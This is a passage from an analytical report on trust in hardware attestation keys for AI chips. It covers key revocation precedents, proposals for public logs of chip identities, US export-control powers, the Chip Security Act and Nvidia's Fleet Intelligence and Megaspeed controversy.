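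Phone makers don't run this hierarchy themselves. Since Android 8.0, they have had to install an attestation key that Google supplies for each batch of phones. The Android Developers Blog (2019) lists accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker as reasons for revoking a key. Google found ordinary revocation lists too inflexible, so it now publishes its own list of revoked certificates' serial numbers, with the reason for each revocation.

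As with login keys, phones share a key to protect privacy. If that key leaks, revoking it can make a whole manufacturing batch fail the check, including phones that nobody has tampered with, according to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*. Google could presumably revoke every key it had supplied to one manufacturer, but there is no documented case of this.

A phone with a revoked key still makes calls and runs most apps, because most apps never check for revocation. *KeyDroid* (2025), a large study of Android apps, found that developers requested attestation for only 0.98% of the keys their apps created. But the phone's owner might lose access to protected content such as films, and perhaps to Google Pay, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, and couldn't fix this without having the manufacturer repair the phone.

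Google has since changed the system so that phones can recover. The factory now reads out a public key from each phone, and the private key stays inside. Google later sends the phone short-lived certificates over the internet. If someone finds a flaw, Google can revoke those certificates and issue new ones once the phone has been repaired, as Android Police explains. Under the old system, it had to revoke the built-in key. Google still has to trust the factory to send it public keys only from real phones, so the new system protects better against leaked keys than against a dishonest manufacturer.

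### How the cases compare

| Case | Who decided | How much they rejected at once | Did the hardware stay usable? | What happened to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, weak keys (2017) | The police and the cabinet | Certificates of 760,000 cards | Yes, after renewal | Gemalto faced a claim for failing to warn the state |
| Estonia, keys made outside the chip (2018) | The police | Certificates of about 12,500 cards | Only as identity documents | Gemalto faced a €152 million claim |
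| Login keys | The FIDO Alliance warns, and each website decides | A model, or devices that share a key | Yes, on websites that still accept them | No known removal |
| Android phones | Google, though each app decides whether to check | Usually a batch | Yes, without some services | No known removal |

The number of devices distrusted together depended on what they had in common. Estonia had to suspend 760,000 certificates because the chips all used the same flawed method to generate keys. For login keys and phones, the group is the set of devices that share an attestation key. Nvidia gives each chip its own identity key, so a relying party could reject one chip without affecting others.

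Whether the hardware stayed usable depended mostly on whether it could get a new key. *T-Edge* (2024), a design for secure computing outside data centres, explains that nobody can replace a leaked root secret stored in a device's fuses unless the maker left spare ones. The maker can, however, erase a secret stored in battery-backed memory and write a new one. A fused key like the H100's is therefore closer to the old Android keys than to the Estonian ones.

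Hardware makers faced milder consequences than certificate authorities. Browsers permanently removed DigiNotar from their trusted lists after it did not disclose a break-in for six weeks. Infineon took four months to pass on a warning about its chips, but Estonia kept using them. It had little choice, because more than half the population already had identity cards containing those chips. Even the renewed cards relied on Infineon's chip to generate the new keys and keep them secret.

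## Could a chipmaker's endorsements be audited and publicly logged?

Estonia published its cardholders' certificates, so a researcher could show that Gemalto had put the same private key in different people's cards. No comparable public list of Nvidia's chip identities is known to exist, so outsiders can't look for similar mistakes. A log modelled on Certificate Transparency (CT) could provide one. But CT works because website owners can recognise certificates they never asked for, and it is less clear who could do that for a chip.

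### What would go into the log?

The log would need to include the certificate for each chip's device identity key, the intermediate certificates above it, and the chipmaker's files of approved firmware hashes.

A factory could log a chip's certificate during testing. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes that stage for Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a chip that holds its identity. The chip requests a certificate and attaches a code that shows the request is authentic. A test machine passes both to a hardware security module, which checks the code and signs the certificate. The factory could then send the certificate to two independent logs and keep their signed receipts. The chip wouldn't have to store the receipts, because a verifier could fetch them separately, as it already does with some of Nvidia's certificates, which it gets from the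 driver.

Verifiers would have to reject any chip without log receipts. Otherwise, a thief with a factory's signing key could certify false identities without logging them. Requiring receipts would force the thief to log the forgeries, where the chipmaker could see them.

Chips already in data centres have no receipts from the log. The chipmaker could log them from its production records by a fixed date, after which verifiers would reject any chip missing from the log. A dishonest chipmaker could add false identities while doing this, so the older chips would need to be counted especially carefully.

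The log could use hash trees, as Certificate Transparency (CT) does, to stop its operator from quietly deleting entries. The chipmaker shouldn't be the only operator, since it has the strongest motive to hide a false entry.

### Who would recognise a false entry?

Suppose a chipmaker reports shipping 100,000 chips last year, but the log contains 100,400 new identities. Who could determine whether any of those identities are false?

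An honest chipmaker could compare the public log with its own production records to find extra keys certified by a thief or a careless factory. This is the nearest equivalent to a website owner spotting an unfamiliar certificate. The check wouldn't help if the chipmaker created the false identities itself.

Buyers know which chips they received. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that sets standards for data-centre hardware, lets a buyer issue its own certificate for each device on arrival. This is partly meant to protect buyers if someone later steals the maker's keys. If buyers also reported these certificates to the log, they would confirm that most of the 100,400 identities had reached a customer. But a buyer can't tell whether an identity it never received is false, because the chip might have gone to another customer. A buyer involved in the fraud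 could also confirm false identities.

The foundry, which makes the silicon, knows how many wafers it delivered. If it delivered 2,000 wafers with room for 60 chips each, there could be at most 120,000 chips. But some chips always have defects, and an error of one percentage point in the estimated share of good chips changes the estimated number of good chips by 1,200, which is three times the gap the regulator is trying to explain.

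The company that packages the chips has better figures because it handles them individually. Makers of the memory that goes into each package could provide another count. The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) recommends auditing how many parts a factory produces and scraps, and how many certificates its signing key has issued. These suppliers all want the chipmaker's business, so a regulator should compare several counts instead of relying on one.

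Customs officials are more independent, but their records usually list a shipment's category, value and quantity, not the identities of the chips. Many chips cross borders inside servers, and others never leave the country. An auditor using customs records might notice 20,000 missing chips, but probably not 400 extra identities.

### Explaining the extra 400

The gap could have several causes, and most of them are innocent.

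| Possible explanation | Innocent? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips failed a late test after the factory had certified them | Yes | Scrap records and the scrapped chips |
| Finished chips are still in a warehouse | Yes | A stock count and a signed reply from each chip |
| The chipmaker kept chips for testing or sent them out as warranty replacements | Yes | Laboratory inventories and returns records |
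| The factory certified some chips twice after an interrupted test | Yes | Two keys with the same serial number |
| An employee or a thief certified keys that aren't in any chip | No | Identities missing from the production records |
| The chipmaker created false identities for a customer | No | A physical inspection or an insider's testimony |
| The chipmaker secretly sold 400 real chips | No | Packaging or memory counts above the declared sales |

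Suppose the records show that 250 of the chips were scrapped, 90 were in a warehouse and 40 were in the chipmaker's laboratories. That leaves 20 identities unaccounted for. The regulator could suspend them with little harm, because an honest owner could bring in the chip and have its identity restored. The regulator should also reject the 250 scrapped identities, in case someone retrieves a chip from the scrap or has kept a copy of its key.

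A matching total wouldn't prove the chipmaker was honest either. The chipmaker could leave 400 real chips out of the log and add 400 false identities, keeping the total at 100,000. Its customer could then declare the false identities to the regulator and run the 400 unlogged chips in secret. Verifiers would reject those chips, but the customer would never show them to a verifier.

Random physical inspections are a better way to catch identities that don't correspond to a real chip. If there were 400 of these among 100,400 identities, an inspector would have to pick about 750 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

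### When two machines have the same key

A log wouldn't reveal a copied key, because there would still be one identity for one chip and all the counts would match. A buyer with a copy of an H100's key could move the chip to a secret data centre and use the key on an ordinary computer at the declared site to impersonate the chip.

The regulator could notice if both machines used the key. For example, the hidden chip might sign a report for a customer who wants proof that their data is protected. If the customer's verifier shares that report with the regulator, the regulator can see that the same identity has been active elsewhere.

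Internet addresses are weak evidence of location, because the buyer could have forwarded the messages. Reply times are stronger, since each millisecond allows a distance of at most 150 kilometres. Suppose two servers, *D* kilometres apart, send the same identity different random numbers within a minute of each other and get replies after *t*₁ and *t*₂ milliseconds. A single chip could have sent both replies only if

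*D* ≤ 150 × (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Frankfurt and Singapore are about 10,000 kilometres apart. If servers in both cities get replies within 20 milliseconds, one machine could have sent both only if the cities were at most 6,000 kilometres apart, so at least two machines must have the key. If the replies take 40 milliseconds each, the limit is 12,000 kilometres, and the test is inconclusive.

A careful buyer would never let the hidden chip sign anything, so this method would mostly catch careless buyers. A surprise inspection could also detect copied keys. If an inspector switches off a chip and replies signed with its key still arrive, somebody has a copy of the key.

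*Proof of Cloud* proposes adding the data centre operator's endorsement to the chipmaker's. A thief with a copied chip key would then also need the operator's help. This helps a tenant who trusts the operator, but here the operator may be the one cheating.

An inspector could also measure a physical property of the chip, which isn't part of the key. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed how long each processing unit in a GPU took to read from different parts of memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it reliably distinguished two GPUs. But these were different models, and the paper relies on earlier research to claim that the pattern can distinguish GPUs of the same model. If a chipmaker recorded the pattern before shipping each chip, an inspector could compare it with that of the chip at the declared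 site. The paper recommends the method for cooperative hosts, and a dishonest host might replay a recording of the real chip's timings.

### Three levels of openness about firmware

A log of approved firmware would have far fewer entries than a log of chips, and outsiders could learn more from it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels, each of which adds new reviewers:

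1. The maker's own staff review the code. They sign a statement containing the firmware's hash and publish it in a log that somebody else runs.
2. Outside reviewers get the source code, compile it themselves and check that the result has the same hash. They publish signed reviews.
3. The maker publishes the source code, so anyone can review it.

At level 1, outsiders still can't tell what the firmware does, but the maker can't later deny having released it. Suppose Nvidia approved special firmware that undercounted one customer's calculations. If verifiers accepted only logged firmware, Nvidia would have to log that version too, and the regulator could ask why it existed. At level 2, the reviewers might find the undercounting in the code.

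Outside review takes time, but a maker sometimes has to fix a security flaw quickly. The framework lets the maker release the fix with a signed promise that it will be reviewed by a certain date. A regulator could accept the firmware until then and reject it if no review appeared.

The quality of a review depends on the reviewer, and serious flaws have survived in widely used open-source software. The framework also does not cover the hardware, because nobody has found a scalable way to verify that a chip matches its published design with the certainty possible for software. Apple takes high-resolution images of components during the manufacture of its private AI servers, and an inspector could take apart randomly chosen chips. Both methods make tampering harder, but neither could rule out that someone at the factory had copied a key.

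### Existing logs and registries

No public log of AI chip identities seems to exist, but several companies have built parts of one.

Microsoft runs a private log of this kind, called Project Odyssey, for the security chips in its cloud servers. Suppliers upload signed lists of the chips' identities to a database, and an append-only ledger exposes any later changes. Microsoft can check the identities during assembly, when the racks arrive and before a server starts work, and it repeats the checks periodically. Factories can evidently report identities as part of normal production. Microsoft uses the system to detect tampering and swapped parts, but a false identity could still pass if a supplier put it on the original list.

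Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry of machines with Intel processors. A user with a machine's identifier can look up its zone and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. Flashbots, whose verification software uses the registry, says it can show whether a service runs in a Google data centre or "potentially someone's basement". The registry covers only Google's own machines. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of companies, is building an append-only registry that would link hardware from different providers to verified locations, according to zkVerify (2025), a member.

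Logs of software are more common. Google uses one for its Pixel phones. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is a web page that lists firmware versions for its AI chips and the status of their reference files. This is useful, but a company can change a web page without leaving a public record. Server operators often have even less information. Unmitigated Risk's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* reports that organisations typically record hashes from machines they believe are clean, because there is no shared registry. If one of those machines already had bad firmware, that firmware's hash would end up on the approved list.

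### Who would audit the factory?

A log can't show whether somebody copied a key while the factory was making the chip. An auditor would have to examine the equipment and the people who operate it.

Existing reviews focus on the device and its firmware. Under the Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (S.A.F.E., 2023), a device maker hires an approved reviewer to look for weaknesses. The device maker can't hire a reviewer it controls, and a reviewer can lose its approval for serious mistakes, such as endorsing firmware with built-in passwords. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities when it reviewed Caliptra under this scheme, and Caliptra's developers fixed them before NCC Group published its report.

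The scheme also shows that trade secrets don't have to prevent an audit. Reviewers can read the source code, circuit diagrams and internal design documents under a confidentiality agreement, while the public gets a short signed report with the firmware's hash and a list of vulnerabilities. However, *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains that a device can't pass or fail a review, and that reviewers publish nothing unless the maker asks them to. A maker that dislikes the results can keep them private, but it then can't claim the endorsement.

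Since January 2026, reviewers have also had a set of baseline requirements for devices, including GPUs. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that if a device misses a requirement, the reviewer records whether it is secure anyway.

Even a perfect review of the firmware wouldn't reveal that a factory worker had certified 400 extra keys. To detect that, an auditor would have to find out who can operate the signing equipment, watch the factory create new signing keys, and compare the number of certificates signed with the number in the log. The auditor would also have to check whether private keys ever leave the chips.

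Good design can reduce how much an auditor has to inspect. Open Se Cura, an open-source chip project, describes a system that doesn't rely on the foundry or the packaging company to protect device secrets or signing keys. Apart from the chip itself, only a provisioning machine connected to a hardware security module handles secrets on the factory floor. An auditor could concentrate on that machine instead of the whole supply chain.

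The web's experience suggests that the chipmaker shouldn't choose the auditor or decide what the auditor sees. DigiNotar passed its yearly audits, and Symantec's partner CrossCert limited what its auditor would sample. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by appointing the auditor, charging the chipmaker for the work and allowing unannounced visits. It could also compare the factory's signing records with the log all year round, so that a worker couldn't avoid detection by waiting for the auditor to leave.

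Relying parties can require reviews if makers need something from them. ivision, a firm that does S.A.F.E. reviews, says Microsoft requires one every year for start-up firmware that companies submit for its signature. They want the signature because many computers won't run the firmware without it. A chipmaker that could sell its chips without a regulator's approval would have less reason to admit the regulator's auditors.

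### Sales figures and customers

A chipmaker could reasonably object that a public log would reveal how many chips it makes each week. If the entries named buyers, competitors could also see who was building a large data centre. Governments might object to publishing details of chips for military use.

One solution is to publish only a hash of each certificate. Someone who has a chip's certificate can check that its hash is in the log, while other people see a meaningless number. Hashing only the serial number wouldn't be enough, because if serial numbers had ten digits, a gaming GPU could try all 10 billion in seconds. A whole certificate is much harder to guess because it contains an unpredictable public key. The log could also include a separate hash of each public key, which would let anyone spot two chips with the same key, as in the Gemalto case.

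Hashes still reveal the number of chips. The chipmaker could hide this by adding dummy entries, such as hashes of the word "dummy" and a random number. It would give the contents behind every hash to the regulator, which could check them and exclude the dummies from its count. The chipmaker couldn't later pass off a dummy entry as a real chip's, because it would have to find a certificate with the same hash.

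Another option is to let only regulators and their auditors read the full log. A buyer could still look up a chip by its identifier, as with Google's registry. Foreign regulators would need their own access to the log or would have to trust another government's account of its contents.

Restricting access to logs would have done serious damage on the web, where outsiders such as Andrew Ayer found bad certificates by searching public logs. But members of the public would be much less likely to spot a false chip identity. A chipmaker would have little reason to keep a log of firmware hashes secret, because the hashes reveal little about sales and Nvidia already gives them to verifiers.

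## What powers do regulators have over AI chipmakers today?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, must approve many of American chipmakers' foreign sales. It decides who abroad may buy the most powerful AI chips, and it can punish a company that ships them without permission. Nearly all of its powers concern where the chips go, so it is much less clear what BIS could do about a chipmaker that signed a false certificate.

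### Licences, letters and penalties

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a licence to send particular goods to particular places. It can grant a licence application, grant it with conditions, or refuse it. It can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send that company the goods BIS specifies. More narrowly, BIS can use an "is informed" letter to tell one exporter that it needs a licence to ship to one customer.

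The maximum civil fine for an export violation is a few hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger, so an illegal shipment worth $100 million could bring a $200 million fine. A deliberate violation is a crime that carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in American exports.

In April 2018, BIS imposed a denial order, one of its harshest sanctions, on ZTE for lying to it. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that depended on American parts, had admitted to illegal shipments to Iran, then falsely told BIS that it had disciplined the employees involved. Within a month of the order, ZTE had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, replace its board and accept a compliance team chosen by BIS.

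BIS also has almost as much discretion as a browser's root program. The 2018 act exempts it from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and consider comments before the rule takes effect, and from most ordinary court review. If BIS refused a company a licence because it had lost confidence in that company, as Mozilla lost confidence in TrustCor, the refusal would therefore be harder to challenge in court than most regulators' decisions.

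### What a laboratory checks before chips go to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets the conditions in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders. For each chip model, the total computing power it ships to China can be at most half of what it has shipped to American customers. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

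An American laboratory must test at least a sample of the chips in every shipment before export. The laboratory can't have a financial interest in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", much as Mozilla can remove a root certificate.

The laboratory measures processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of connections to other chips. The rule doesn't require it to check identity keys, although it handles real chips and has no stake in the sale. If it tested every chip, it could record each identity certificate and confirm that the certificate belonged to a physical device, but it couldn't confirm that the key hadn't been copied.

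### Chips in overseas data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing time in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts this in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it took effect when BIS published it on November 19. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the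 numbers it processes. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to 15,832 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social networks. It also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is owned by an American company and the exporter files reports.

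Much depends on what the exporter knows. BIS's regulations count deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, and the new rule requires exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers. These provisions require a chipmaker to scrutinize only other companies.

### Which powers cover the keys?

| Power | What it controls | Does it cover the honesty of the maker's keys? |
|---|---|---|
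| Export licences | Which chips go to which countries and buyers | No |
| Entity List and "is informed" letters | Sales to named customers | No |
| January 2026 conditions | Sales of H200-class chips to China | No, the laboratories measure performance |
| November 2026 rule | Overseas data centres and their customers | No, its main provisions concern buyers and locations |
| Penalties for false statements | What companies tell BIS | Possibly, if BIS receives a false endorsement |

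Of BIS's powers, only the ban on false statements comes close to covering false chip identities. If Nvidia knowingly certified a false identity to get an export licence or to mislead BIS during an audit, BIS could probably treat the certificate as a false statement. The Federal Trade Commission might also act if Nvidia had deceived its customers, because US law bans deceptive business practices. In either case, officials would first have to discover that the certificate was false, and neither law gives them a routine way to check, such as a factory audit or a public log.

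### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require exported chips to have some protection against smuggling. It was introduced on May 15, 2025, and has supporters from both parties (FastDemocracy, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026.

Lawmakers then proposed adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the plan on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. The Act is not yet law.

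The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip sent abroad within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Commerce would choose among options such as inspections, company statements and location signals, and one would be enough.

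Commerce would therefore decide what the bill requires of a chipmaker. If it chose inspections, Nvidia might not have to change its chips. If it chose location signals, each chip would have to sign replies to a server, and BIS would rely on Nvidia's certificates to identify the chip that replied. Location signals would catch more dishonest buyers, but they would also make BIS more dependent on the chipmaker's honesty.

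Supporters argue that export limits do little if smugglers can evade them, and that the tracking technology already exists. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm Foster's account.

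Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, supports the aim but thinks the bill is too weak. The bill mentions "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them. Rehman also objects to the one-year deadline, which is longer than the one in the 2025 version.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that location checks would produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs at a feasible price, but have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It favours signals exchanged between chips and servers at known places, backed by physical inspections. To avoid conflicts of interest, it recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers. This would keep the chipmaker from altering the results, but the servers would still have to rely on the chipmaker's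 certificates.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this job. The company announced it in December 2025 and offers it free to owners and tenants of its data-centre chips, mainly for monitoring the chips' condition. The data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each machine to send readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

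The agent can also request attestations once a day or on demand. It gets a signed report from each chip and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The customer sees a pass or a fail and can download the results.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports attestation only on the company's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can send readings through it but not attestations. For those chips, an auditor would depend on software running on the operator's own machines. A dishonest operator could presumably change that software to report chips that were no longer there.

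Nvidia has explained much less about how the tool establishes location. In its technical description, Nvidia says customers can group machines they have enrolled at the same site, but doesn't explain how it would check where the site is. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country chips were in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

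On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia said this would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, the tool covered just over 100,000 of the millions of chips that Nvidia has sold.

Suppose a neocloud in Malaysia bought 5,000 Blackwell chips and secretly resold 200. The missing chips would stop sending attestations from Malaysia, so an auditor would see only 4,800 passes and could ask about the rest. The neocloud might claim the 200 chips had broken, but then it would have to produce them. If Nvidia had given the neocloud 200 false identities to cover the gap, the auditor would see 5,000 passes.

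The requirement is also Nvidia's policy, not a legal duty, so Nvidia could presumably relax it for a favoured customer. Nvidia would be judging its own chips, the kind of conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid.

### The Megaspeed affair

Nvidia was itself under suspicion when it announced the new requirement. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of deals worth $12 billion and allegations that some of the chips may have gone to China.

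Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. It called this voluntary, because Megaspeed wasn't on the Entity List and BIS hadn't sent an "is informed" letter about it.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after reports that he had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspect of spying for China. On November 17, while finance chief Colette Kress was interim chief executive, Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls. Huang was back in the job by November 30, according to *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026).

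Huang denied wrongdoing in a statement to two House committees on December 1. He said he believed Nvidia had complied with export law and hadn't sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, and that he had never given the executive confidential information, according to CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

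The committees then questioned Huang in private for 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. In the statement Gioino quotes, Meeks doesn't link those chips to Megaspeed. The committee's Republican majority said Huang couldn't recall or didn't know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling.

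The government has also faced questions and criticism over its own actions. Meeks asked why the administration hadn't told Nvidia about its concerns, and Scott told the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of its "is informed" letters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its November rule. If Nvidia's account is right, BIS could have stopped the sales by sending one letter, but didn't.

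Huang testified again on December 3, this time in public before the Senate Banking Committee. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the senators' opening statements. Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China.

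These statements and letters concern sales, smuggling and national security. No American official is known to have asked whether Nvidia's chip certificates were accurate or who could use its signing keys. This is reasonable, since nothing in the affair suggests that anyone misused either. But Mozilla removed TrustCor without finding a bad certificate, partly because TrustCor had undisclosed ties and gave unreliable answers. Someone applying Mozilla's test to Nvidia would at least want to know whether the people who approved the Megaspeed sales had any control over the keys.

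The official response instead focused on Nvidia's customers. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the November rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The rule's main provisions restrict where chips go and who can use them. Because Nvidia now uses Fleet Intelligence more widely, BIS auditors will probably rely more on Nvidia's signatures.

### China's questions about backdoors

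On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way to control a device or extract data from it. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to include tracking, and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence.

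Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to both the Chinese regulator and American lawmakers in a blog post. He argued that chips should never have backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

Chinese officials could influence buyers without settling the technical question. In August 2025, they discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Their motives are hard to separate, because China also wanted its companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei. Even a regulator without that interest would have had trouble checking Nvidia's denial, since most of the firmware is secret.

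The Chip Security Act could make this dispute worse. Beijing denounced the plan to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). An American auditor would welcome a chip that can prove its location, but the Chinese regulator cited that ability as a reason for suspicion. Nvidia would have to persuade the Americans that the location reports were genuine and the Chinese that the location feature could do nothing else.

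## What would happen if a regulator stopped trusting a chipmaker's keys?

US export law gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) little say over a chipmaker's keys today. A future law could require AI companies to register their chips and prove with regular attestations that they still have them. A regulator could then stop accepting one chipmaker's certificates, as browser makers have done with certificate authorities. If it did this to Nvidia, every Nvidia chip in the country would keep running, but the regulator would ignore the chips' attestations.

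Browser makers can threaten to stop trusting a certificate authority because doing so hurts the authority's business, does little harm to the browser maker, and leaves customers free to switch to other suppliers, and because outsiders can see misconduct. All four conditions are weaker for chips.

### Who would bear the loss?

When browsers reject a website's certificate, the site starts losing visitors at once. A chip whose key a regulator rejects can still train models, so its owner loses nothing unless the law forbids running chips without accepted keys. Even with such a law, rejecting chips already in use would punish their owners, while the chipmaker would already have been paid. Certificate authorities need customers to renew every few months, but a chipmaker sells each chip once, so it would suffer only if owners demanded refunds or bought their next chips elsewhere.

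Buyers have few alternatives to Nvidia. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, which include GPUs, at about 90%. Its share is smaller when measured by computing power. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts it at just over 60%, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths.

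One reason for the gap is price. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e chip can do about 93% as many operations per second as an H100, but it costs Google about $4,000, while an H100 costs its buyer about $25,000. The share of computing power is more useful to a regulator, because it shows how much computing the regulator could no longer monitor. A browser that rejects one authority can still check websites certified by others. If a country's mix of chips resembled the world's, a regulator that rejected Nvidia's root would lose its reports on most of the computing it oversees.

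The library in the earlier examples could replace a rejected certificate in minutes, for free, and keep the same server. The owner of a distrusted H100 may need a different chip, because the identity key is fixed in the silicon. Replacing a million H100s would cost about $25 billion, plus the cost of any new servers.

There might not be enough chips to buy, either. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the Google chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. Half of one quarter's output could in theory replace a million H100s. But Huxiu reports that the big cloud companies are building data centres faster than chip supply is growing, so few chips are likely to be spare. Owners would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

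Nvidia's position may weaken. Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports an estimate by Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan's asset management arm that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025 but accounts for only 39% of the computing infrastructure that leading AI companies have arranged to buy. More competition would make it easier for a regulator to reject any one maker's keys.

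Some of the competitors create a different problem because they use the chips they design. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, three-quarters of it from its own chips. For roughly 19% of the total, the company that vouches for the chips also owns them, so no independent buyer could confirm how many had arrived. But a regulator that rejected these chips would at least be punishing the company responsible.

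In most other cases, the loss would fall on a few very large customers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. They could lobby hard against a decision that idled their chips, but also put pressure on the chipmaker. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, attributes $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue to the largest cloud companies, several of which are developing alternatives. These companies pay Nvidia directly and could move some of their spending elsewhere, an option web users don't have with a certificate authority. But the customers would mainly want certificates that regulators accept, and one with something to hide might prefer a chipmaker willing to sign false ones.

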